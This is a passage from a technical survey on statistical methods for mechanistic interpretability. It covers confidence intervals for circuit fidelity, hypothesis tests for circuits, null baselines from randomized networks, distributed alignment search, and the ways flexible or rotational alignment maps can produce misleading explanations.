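| Random, 256 | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |
| Soft, 64 | 0.462 | 0.929 | 1,813 | Not certified |
| Variance-based, 128 | 0.493 | 0.917 | 4,725 | Not certified |
| Variance-based, 64 | 0.364 | 0.633 | Not certified | Not certified |

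At p = 0.5, none of the twelve reduced networks came near a fidelity of 0.90. Asiaee ran 5,000 tests on each, which gave a half-width of 0.046, so a larger sample would not have certified any of them at that level. At p = 0.1, six were certified at 0.90. Only the intervention distribution had changed, so a statement that a reduced network "has a certified fidelity of 0.90" is incomplete without the value of p.

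Even a network with a random half of its neurons removed passed the test at p = 0.1. Swapping a tenth of the coordinates probably leaves most predictions unchanged, in which case the test mainly measures whether the two networks agree on ordinary images. This is the inert-site problem again, and a narrow interval does not fix it.

The number of tests needed for certification is noisy when the score is close to the threshold. The variance-based network with 128 neurons needed 4,725 tests in the table but a median of 1,217 in the five-run comparison of search methods. Hard pruning scored about 0.10, which is chance level for ten digits, even in a version that kept 384 neurons. Random removal scored 0.988 at that size. Sampling error can't explain such a gap, and an interval can't be used to tell whether the cause is the method or a mistake in applying it.

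To compare two explanations, one should test both on the same swaps and compute an interval for the difference, so that cases that are hard for both cancel out. At p = 0.5 and 256 neurons, soft replacement disagreed with the full network 3.3 percentage points less often than random removal. The Hoeffding interval for this difference had a half-width of 6.7 points, so the difference could have been due to chance. The betting interval had a half-width of 1.6 points, which was narrow enough to establish a small advantage for soft replacement.

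Under large swaps, the score also depended on the measure of agreement. At p = 0.5, one reduced network scored 0.674 when Asiaee compared only the predicted digits and 0.578 when he compared the full sets of predicted probabilities, and the intervals for the two scores did not overlap. The intervals for the two measures overlapped when p was 0.2 or less.

### IOI circuits of three to thirteen heads

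The second experiment returned to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt and restored the activations of a few attention heads from the original prompt. The score for each test is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

where each term is the model's preference for the correct name over the other one. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1, because the intervals need bounded scores. As a result, a patch that overshoots looks the same as one that restores the behavior exactly.

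| Heads restored | Average recovery, 2,000 tests | Tests to certify 0.90, betting | Tests to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 tests, the betting intervals had half-widths of about 0.005, and the Hoeffding intervals had half-widths of about 0.070. The Hoeffding intervals did not certify the two smallest sets at 0.90, and they needed nearly all 2,000 tests to certify the others. Betting intervals thus make a precise statement practical when each test requires a full run of the model.

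The precise statement barely distinguishes the circuits. The three-head circuit reached certification at 0.90 almost as fast as the thirteen-head circuit, and the seven-head circuit scored slightly below the three-head one. At a threshold of 0.95, the circuits differ more in how quickly they are certified, though all five pass.

The three heads copy the name to the output, so their activations from the original prompt already contain the result of the earlier steps. Restoring those activations can bring back the right answer even if the hypothesis is wrong about those steps. Asiaee acknowledges that the intervals cannot guarantee that a metric captures the mechanism. They address estimation (how accurately a finite sample measures a chosen average) but not identification (whether the proposed abstraction captures the network's causal structure). Running 200,000 tests instead of 2,000 would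 reduce the uncertainty in the three heads' recovery to a fraction of a percentage point, but it would not show how the model determined which name to copy.

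## Null hypotheses and random baselines

To interpret a finding that three attention heads recover 96% of a behavior, one needs to know what three randomly chosen heads would recover, or what the same analysis would find in a network without the mechanism. A null hypothesis specifies this comparison. Interpretability researchers have used three kinds of null hypothesis.

| Null hypothesis | What the researcher compares the score with | What rejecting it supports |
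|---|---|---|
| Chance | Guessing, or a site with no effect | The intervention does something relevant |
| Random mechanism | The same analysis of a random circuit, direction or network | The result depends on this circuit or network in particular |
| Idealized claim | The result expected if the claim were true | The claim is false as stated |

A random mechanism is usually harder to beat than chance, particularly if it goes through the same search as the real one. Wu and colleagues tested Alpaca with an untrained random rotation, which was at a disadvantage against the learned one. They also ran their full search on the token just before the first digit of the price, where they expected nothing to align. A high score there would have shown that the search alone can produce high scores.

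A researcher who believes in the mechanism hopes to reject the first two null hypotheses, but not to reject the idealized claim when it is the null.

### A suite of tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed the first full suite of hypothesis tests for circuits. They define a circuit as a set of edges, the connections between attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. To run a circuit alone, they usually replace the activations on every other edge with activations from a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but different key words. To knock a circuit out, they replace the activations on its own edges instead.

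Their first three tests compare a circuit with an ideal, and the last two compare it with random circuits.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | The circuit passes if the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Distance of the observed share from 50% | Does not reject the null |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the model's scores are independent of the intact model's scores | HSIC, a measure of dependence that includes nonlinear relationships, compared with its value after shuffling | Does not reject the null |
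| Minimality (for each edge) | With probability above 90%, removing the edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge | Share of irrelevant edges whose removal changes the score less | Does not reject the null for any edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit with probability below 90% | Share of 100 random circuits that are less faithful | Rejects the null |
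| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random circuit with probability at most 90% | Share of 100 random circuits whose removal does less damage | Rejects the null |

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, but nobody knows in advance which edges those are. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume it is irrelevant, remove one of its edges and record the change in score. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. Because they test many edges, they apply the Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for each edge stricter. To pass the sufficiency test at the 5% level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits.

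They applied the suite to six circuits. Two come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known. One reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are "x". Researchers had found the other four in trained models:

- induction
- IOI
- docstring, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function
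- greater-than, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs on which the circuit beat the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass (always tied) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Pass (always tied) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
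| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

Two of the passes need qualification. The researchers could not run the equivalence test on the compiled circuits, because these match their models by design and there were no wins to count. The main text reports that the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from irrelevant ones.

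Shi and colleagues then removed edges from the circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, about 20% in the IOI circuit, and a few in the docstring circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The faithfulness of the IOI circuit rose and fell as they removed more edges, possibly because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

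The comparisons with random circuits were more favorable. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30%. These results are weaker evidence than they seem if a circuit has many essential edges, because even a very large random circuit can fail by missing one of them. If a circuit needs 50 particular edges, a random 90% of the model's edges contains all of them only about 0.5% of the time, assuming independent draws.

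In the partial necessity test, knocking out any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed this test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. Strangely, for the IOI and greater-than circuits, replacing the activations along every edge in the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when the researchers replaced activations with zeros, and they concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

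### How a small sample can help a circuit pass

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study type II error in the equivalence and independence tests. A circuit passes these tests when they fail to reject the null hypothesis, so it can pass just because there is too little data.

Suppose a circuit beats the full model on 30% of all possible inputs, outside the permitted range of 40% to 60%. With a sample of 20 inputs, the equivalence test rejects the null only if the circuit beats the full model on at most 3 or at least 17 of them, so the circuit would pass about 89% of the time. With 200 inputs, it would pass about 10% of the time, so a researcher could improve a circuit's chances of passing by collecting less data.

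Low power might also explain why the induction circuit passed the independence test. The induction dataset contained only 40 text sequences, and the circuit's HSIC rounds to 0.001, the same value as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed. HSIC values from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, so this doesn't show that the pass was an error, but the published results don't rule out an error either. The minimality test is similarly biased toward passing a circuit, because its null hypothesis is that an edge matters, and the Bonferroni correction makes that hypothesis harder to reject.

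*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the general rule that a non-significant result is consistent with both equivalence and insufficient power.

### Equivalence tests

A true equivalence test makes a meaningful difference the null hypothesis. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. If Δ is the true difference, the hypotheses are:

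- null: |Δ| ≥ δ
- alternative: |Δ| < δ

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe this as inverting the burden of proof. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). The null hypothesis of one test is that Δ is −δ or lower, and that of the other is that Δ is δ or higher. The researcher may claim equivalence at the 5% level only if both tests reject their null hypotheses at that level. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for Δ to lie between −δ and δ.

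Suppose a circuit beats the full model on 10 of 20 inputs. The 90% interval for its true win rate is about 30% to 70%, so the researcher can't claim that the rate is between 40% and 60%. With 100 wins on 200 inputs, the interval is about 44% to 56%, so the researcher can make that claim. Even then, the circuit could win narrowly on half of the inputs and lose badly on the other half. Setting a margin for the difference in scores instead of the win rate would address part of this problem.

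Failing an equivalence test doesn't show that two methods differ. Knopov and Shvai revisited an experiment that compared two ways of training a model, with two training runs each. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other, inside the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the test gave a p-value of 0.33. In their simulation, an experiment of this size established equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence would require twelve runs per method.

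*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* combines an equivalence test with a random baseline to study MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. When a block is ablated by replacing its output with an average, any change of the same size at that point in the network might reduce accuracy as much. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the block computed something useful, although researchers usually conclude that it does. To account for this, the paper compares each ablation with a null that adds the same list of changes in a shuffled order, which preserves the size of the change but not its content.

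On 50,000 images, the smallest MambaVision model was almost equally accurate after real and shuffled ablations. The 90% interval for the extra accuracy loss from real ablation, averaged over blocks, was −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points, inside the equivalence margin of ±0.10. In some blocks of two other image models, real ablation reduced accuracy more than shuffled ablation did, by up to 4.2 points in one model and 1.0 in the other, so the method can detect an effect of content.

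This conclusion depends heavily on the margin. The researchers chose it after a pilot but before the main experiment, and they note that two equally valid shuffles of one block often differ by about that much. But ablating a single block lowered performance by only 0.34 points on average, so an effect smaller than the margin could still be a large part of the damage. Averaging over blocks can also hide positive and negative effects that cancel. To address both problems, the researchers compared the squared effects of individual blocks with the squared damage. On this measure, the share of the damage due to content was about as large in MambaVision as in one of the two comparison models.

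Researchers could apply a non-inferiority test, the one-sided version of an equivalence test, to IIA. For example, they might claim that IIA is at most two percentage points below the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. To support that claim, the whole confidence interval for IIA minus accuracy would have to lie above −2 points.

### Dead salmon and randomized networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals appeared to predict the situations. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

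*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. It calls a result a "dead salmon" when a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In a simple example, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Some directions in its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove such weak correlations. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than those in a randomized network.

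The proposed remedy is to run the complete analysis on B null networks as well as on the real one. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1)

For example, suppose a trained network has an IIA of 92%. If none of 20 randomized networks reaches that score after the same search, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p = 2/21, or about 0.095. Counting the observed result among the null results keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any B, and it means p can never be zero. The permutation test that Shi and colleagues used for independence doesn't count the observed result, so it can return zero.

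The paper reports three probing experiments, each with 100 randomized networks, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01.

In the first, the researchers trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes on every layer of the pretrained model did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the same layer of the randomized networks, although the gap grew in later layers. The accuracy of these probes is therefore not good evidence that BERT computes something about sentiment, though, as with the circuit tests, failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it computes nothing about it.

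The second experiment used probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers beat the randomized networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the numbers that represent each token at the input, and random layers preserve it. Comparing the model with guessing gives it credit for this information, whereas comparing it with the randomized networks helps isolate what training added.

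The third experiment tested whether the language model Pythia-160m represents where places are. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the model's activations on place names. The researchers kept the input representations of the tokens and randomized only the layers above them. The input representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The pretrained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random results. That multiple is so large partly because the random networks varied little. The difference is strong evidence that the pretrained layers add some spatial information, but most of what the probe finds was already in the input representations.

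### What each kind of null can rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to construct a null, and each answers a different question.

| Null | What it preserves | Explanation that a score above it makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| All weights randomized | Architecture and inputs | The architecture, the inputs and the analysis are enough to produce the score |
| Some blocks reinitialized | The rest of the trained network | The score comes entirely from the parts left intact |
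| Random rotation of activations | All the information and all distances between activations | Any choice of directions would work as well |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its inputs | The method can fit arbitrary labels equally well |
| Partially trained network | Everything learned up to that point | The structure was already present earlier in training |

Some of these nulls are uninformative for some methods. For example, rotating the activations before training a linear probe leaves its accuracy essentially unchanged, because the probe can compensate for the rotation. A method that searches over all rotations for the best alignment can also compensate for it.

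A fully randomized network is often too easy to beat. It can't perform the task, so many wrong explanations of a trained network would score higher than any explanation of a random one. In the entailment experiment with BERT, for instance, an algorithm that stored a single word reached an IIA of up to 98%. Beating a randomized network shows that training matters, but not which algorithm the network learned. With a flexible enough alignment map, however, even random networks can score 100%, so no result from a trained network can beat them.

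The compute required is rarely a good reason to omit a null. Rotating activations, reinitializing a block or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the network, and 20 null runs are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Still, the paper notes that researchers typically report IIA without an uncertainty estimate or a null. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for circuit claims that includes "sanity checks against null baselines".

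### Nulls for interchange interventions

Recent studies that replace activations have started to use random baselines, but not all of these baselines go through the same selection as the real result. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) compares a learned set of directions with a non-overlapping random set, and rescales the random replacement to match the size of the learned one. This controls for the size of the change but not for the search, because only the learned directions were optimized.

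*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) repeats part of the head selection in its random baseline. The researchers insert random activations into each attention head, rank the heads by how well this happens to work, and then insert random activations into the top heads together. The random condition therefore benefits from picking the best heads, as the real condition does.

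*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats the whole selection procedure with labels swapped within matched pairs. None of the 99 null runs matched the real result, which gives p = 1/100. The paper adds that rejecting this null does not prove the mechanism is unique.

Another baseline is to swap the whole activation vector instead of a learned part of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that copying the whole vector at a site from the source run involves no learning, so its effect must come from the network. They compared this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions to swap. In six small language models, swapping the learned direction changed the output significantly more than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

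For example, they changed a film review from positive to negative and measured how much the model's preference between "great" and "terrible" shifted. At the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole vector produced 9% of that shift, while copying only the learned direction produced 86%.

Part of a vector can have a larger effect than the whole vector because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up. If one part moves the output by 0.86 and the whole moves it by 0.09, the remaining parts must move it back by about 0.77. A search for larger effects will tend to find a part like this. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole vector, most of the excess disappeared.

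They propose a *route test* for each site:

1. Measure the effect of the learned direction.
2. Measure the effect of the whole vector, either alone or as an addition to a swap of one other part of the sentence at the same layer. Choose between these options on the training pairs and measure on the test pairs.
3. Compute intervals for both effects and for the difference by resampling the test pairs.
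4. If the whole vector has a clear positive effect, report the learned effect as a multiple of it.
5. If only the learned direction has a clear effect, and it is significantly larger than that of the whole vector, label it "off-route".

The test found 4,300 off-route sites. Most of the learned effects at these sites were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. Even so, a claim that the network uses such a site would rest on an effect that copying the network's own activations in full does not produce.

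This reference suits experiments in which a successful swap should produce the source's answer, as in all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks. It would be misleading for the hierarchical equality task. There, copying the whole layer copies Q as well as P, so a correct site for P should score higher than the whole layer.

In such cases, the null could be an algorithm that the network almost certainly does not run. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. If the same search finds a high IIA for it, a high IIA for a plausible algorithm is weak evidence that the network implements that algorithm. The paper reports spurious alignments in trained models on two tasks, agreement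 between words and two-digit addition, using linear alignment maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

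## How a flexible alignment can fit any algorithm

Researchers can find an alignment even if the network does not run the algorithm, because they use the algorithm's predictions as the targets of their search. They choose the alignment map that makes the network's outputs agree best with those predictions, then cite the agreement as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The strength of that evidence depends on how flexible the map is and whether it still works on data not used to fit it.

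### How distributed alignment search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the usual way to learn a rotation of a layer's activations. Each neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector, and a rotation replaces these coordinates with new ones, each a weighted mix of the neurons. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies DAS to the way language models choose pronouns, describes the swap in three steps:

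1. Rotate the base and source activations.
2. Replace k of the base's new coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate back and let the network run on.

If k is 1 and the swapped coordinate measures position along a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

To train the rotation, the researcher draws a base input and a source input and computes the algorithm's counterfactual answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to raise the probability that the network gives this answer after the swap, while the network's weights stay fixed. The training objective depends only on the final output, not on how the k coordinates encode the variable.

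Choosing k directions out of d leaves k(d − k) numbers free to adjust. That is 64 numbers for half the directions in a layer of 16 neurons, and about 262,000 for half of the 1,024 directions in Pythia-410M.

With standard DAS, the researcher has to try different values of k. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca, learns k during training. A later variant, HyperDAS, trains a second network to choose where to intervene. These variants save the researcher work, but they also fit more of the test's settings to the hypothesis.

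### Which data to hold out

A flexible map can memorize its training data. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues fitted a nonlinear map for the copying algorithm to a network trained on hierarchical equality. With 1,000 training interventions, the map reached an IIA above 99% on those interventions, but with 1,280,000, the same kind of map never exceeded 55%, even on its own training data.

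A researcher who uses a held-out set to pick a layer, a value of k or the best of several training runs needs another set for the final score. Chang and colleagues therefore use three separate sets of pairs. They match sites with variables on the first, choose the details of the intervention on the second and compute the final score on the third.

Reporting more than one of these scores helps explain a failure. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry digit inside two versions of a language model working on four-digit arithmetic problems. The researchers trained Boundless DAS three times on each version and kept the run that did best on a tuning set. The selected swaps produced the exact counterfactual answer for 3.1% and 9.4% of the tuning problems, and for 1.6% and 12.5% of the held-out problems. The low scores on both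 sets show that the search had not found a working alignment, so overfitting to the tuning set can't explain the failure.

The researcher also has to decide what should be new about the held-out data.

| What is new in the test | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Pairs of familiar inputs | Memorizing the answers to particular swaps |
| Inputs | Recognizing particular bases or sources |
| Names or objects | A map that works only for the names or objects in its training data |
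| Templates | Dependence on one form of sentence |
| Kinds of counterfactual, such as swapping P and Q together after training on each alone | Alignments that work separately but not in combination |

Holding out pairs is a weak precaution because the inputs in the test pairs also appear in training pairs. If the researcher trains on a random 90% of all the ordered pairs from a thousand inputs, each input appears in about 1,800 training pairs. Holding out a fifth of the inputs is stricter but leaves less data to use. The researcher can train on the 64% of pairs that contain no held-out input and test on the 4% that contain only held-out inputs, but has to set aside the 32% that contain one of each.

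For IOI, the result depended on how the data was split. Sutter and colleagues first used different sentences for training and testing but let the same names appear in both, and with this split they reached 100% on language models with random weights. When they repeated the experiment on Pythia-410M with different names in the two sets, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100%, and a rotation did reasonably well.

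### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any one-to-one function, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some map makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts. They make five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
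- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector from which the network gives that answer, without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. For a layer that is supposed to hold P in the equality task, it goes roughly as follows:

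1. List the activation vectors that the layer can produce without a swap in that layer. Each one identifies the input it came from.
2. Give each vector new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the whole vector. This is possible because one can always assign a different real number to each item in a list. The coordinate for P then determines P, along with everything else about the input.
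3. Swap the coordinate for P. The result combines one coordinate that identifies the source with others that identify the base. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map from coordinates back to activations is still undefined there.
4. Work out the algorithm's answer for this base and source, and send the combination to an unused activation vector from which the network gives that answer. Every answer has a whole region of such vectors, so there is always an unused one.

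In step 4, the map performs the computation that the network is claimed to perform. The network only has to output True from some activation vectors and False from others.

The construction also explains why a network might not need to be able to do the task. For a swap in a single layer, the map determines the answer unless the base and source have the same activations and the swap therefore changes nothing. The fifth assumption matters only in that case.

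The remaining assumptions are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights gives different inputs different activations with probability 1. The third assumption can fail because some models cannot output certain tokens, but this seems rare in practice. A bigger limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a finite sample.

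### What flexible maps can learn in practice

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest selects individual neurons, the second is a rotation, and the third is a RevNet, a neural network that can be run exactly backward. Adding layers to a RevNet makes it more flexible.

On hierarchical equality, the evidence about which layers held P and Q depended on the map. The rotation gave a much lower IIA in the network's third layer than in its first, which might suggest that the third layer no longer held the two variables, but a ten-layer RevNet gave an IIA close to 100% in every layer. In untrained networks, the most flexible map still exceeded 80% in the best of five runs, compared with 50% for an inert site.

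The copying algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. The first object was probably still recoverable, since no two of the 1,280,000 inputs tested had identical activation vectors. But in the third layer, the closest vectors for inputs with the same P and Q were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in P or Q. The RevNet apparently lacked the capacity to separate vectors that close together.

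For IOI, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned the task. With an eight-layer RevNet, the 410-million-parameter model scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although it began to perform the task only after about 3,000 steps. RevNets with one or two layers reached such scores only later in training. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The researchers note that this pattern makes a linear encoding seem more likely, but say they can't formally justify the inference.

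A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. Each network received six objects and had to answer True if (a=b and c=d) or (c=d and e=f). One algorithm first computes the two bracketed conditions, then answers True if either holds. The other first computes whether c=d and whether (a=b or e=f), then answers True if both hold. The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's variables.

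| Algorithm built into the network | Map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketed conditions first | Rotation | about 100% | about 75% |
| Bracketed conditions first | RevNet | about 100% | almost 100% |
| (c=d) and (a=b or e=f) first | Rotation | about 100% | about 65% |
| (c=d) and (a=b or e=f) first | RevNet | about 100% | about 100% |

The rotation distinguished the built-in algorithm from its rival, but the RevNet did not. This is stronger evidence against flexible maps than the results on random networks, because these networks solved the task and the researchers knew which variables they had been trained to hold. Memorizing particular inputs can't explain the scores, since all of them come from newly drawn inputs.

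### The older argument about rocks and walls

Philosophers encountered this problem long before. On early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if we can pair its states with the computation's states so that the physical changes follow the computation's steps. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes implementation trivial. Suppose a rock passes through four physical states as it warms up. If we label the first and third states "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock implements a machine that alternates between A and B, and with other labels it implements a different machine.

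David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also get the causal relationships right, including what the system would have done in other states. In his account, a computation's state has several components, and each must correspond to its own part of the system. The labels on the rock don't meet these requirements, because they cover only the states the rock passed through.

An interchange intervention tests what a network would do if one component had a different value, as Chalmers's criterion seems to require. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a stronger triviality argument. The map it constructs gives each variable its own coordinate and correctly predicts the result of every intervention, yet such a map can be constructed for any algorithm.

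Geiger and colleagues nevertheless keep the permissive definition of implementation. Anyone with the contrived map could control the network perfectly, by setting P and getting the output the algorithm predicts. In their view, the claim that the network implements the algorithm is true but may explain very little. A good explanation should also help predict what the network will do on untested inputs or after further training.

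Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces. If she is using the P-and-Q algorithm, we would expect her to do it with arrows pointing up or down as well. Similarly, a language model that checks whether a price lies between two bounds should also be able to do so when the prices are in Turkish lira. An alignment made to fit only the original cases gives us no reason to expect success on new ones.

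This answer shifts the dispute from the word "implements" to the word "explains". It helps in practice only if researchers can tell which alignments will extend to new cases, and Geiger and colleagues don't give a general rule for telling. They expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between tasks and between biological and artificial systems. They also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the contrived maps even with multilayer RevNets. That is true of the copying algorithm, but RevNets did learn high-scoring alignments for other algorithms, including in random networks.

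### Whether rotations can mislead too

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2023) argues that restricting alignment maps to rotations does not completely solve the problem of flexible maps, because swapping a learned subspace can work through a pathway that is normally inactive.

For example, a network could have three neurons that hold (x, 0, x) on input x, and an output equal to twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the network uses only the third to compute x. But a researcher could swap activations along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, this swap changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the researcher had swapped x. This works because the swap uses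 the difference in the first neuron between the two inputs to change the second neuron, which affects the output but is zero on every ordinary input.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, arguing that the effect may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, that whether it counts as an illusion depends on one's definition of causation, and that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that partly uses directions the output ignores. Atticus Geiger, the lead developer of DAS, co-wrote both this reply and the paper it answered.

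For example, suppose two neurons both hold x and the output reads only the first. A swap along the direction halfway between them changes (1, 1) to (5, 5), which is the source's ordinary activation. The intervention is harmless even though the direction lies partly along a neuron that the output ignores. But in the three-neuron network, the swap produced (3, 2, 1), an activation that no input produces. Comparing activations after a swap with ordinary ones is therefore a useful check, though it would not catch every problem.

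In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a related failure that does not require an inactive pathway. A *parasite feature* combines a direction that separates the inputs by some property with a direction that changes the output, although the model does not use the first to set the second. In their hypothetical example, a language model has an added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and connects to nothing. A learned direction can combine this neuron with the one that determines whether a verb is singular or plural.

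Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. If we take the value along the direction halfway between these two from "the woman" and insert it into "the man", (−2, −1) becomes (0, 1) and the model writes "are" instead of "is", so the verb seems to depend on gender. The number direction is active in ordinary use, so a search for silent pathways would not reveal the problem, although the swap does set the gender neuron to 0, a value it never normally takes.

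Other tests would also reveal the parasite in this toy case. A swap between two sentences about women changes nothing, so the model still writes "is" where the false rule predicts "are". A parasite is harder to detect if the false algorithm gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

Later work has not settled the dispute over definitions, but it limits what we can conclude from a rotation. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm's behavior under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account, even when the alignment map is linear or a rotation. Their experiments did not use pure rotations, so the evidence about ordinary DAS is less direct.

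### Remedies and their assumptions

Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that a network stores each variable in its own set of directions. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in any other way. Some apparent exceptions, such as weekdays arranged in a circle, still fit the assumption, because a circle lies in a plane and a researcher can swap both of the plane's coordinates. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. If a symbol occurs twice, both copies lie along one line and no rotation can give them separate coordinates, so a linear test would miss a real mechanism.

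Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but penalize complexity. This assumes that networks store variables in a form that is simple by the researcher's chosen measure. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how large a gain in IIA justifies an extra layer in a RevNet. Researchers debating the same question about probes proposed measuring a probe's capacity to memorize or the length of its description, but did not settle it. Plotting IIA against the complexity of the map at least shows the tradeoff, which a single score would hide.

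Comparing the score with that of a random network assumes that the main rival explanation is that the network has learned no structure. A stricter control is a network trained to run a rival algorithm, as in the six-object experiment. Few researchers could afford to train one the size of a large language model.

Testing on new inputs assumes that the network stores a variable the same way for familiar and new inputs. If it recorded sameness differently for faces and arrows, an alignment that was correct for faces would fail on arrows. Whether the test exposes a bad alignment also depends on what is new about the inputs. New names exposed the false fit in random language models, but newly drawn objects did not expose the wrong algorithm in the six-object task. A parasite feature could pass both kinds of test, since a direction that separates sentences about men from sentences about women may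 well also separate them when the names and templates are new.

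## Testing many sites and hypotheses at once

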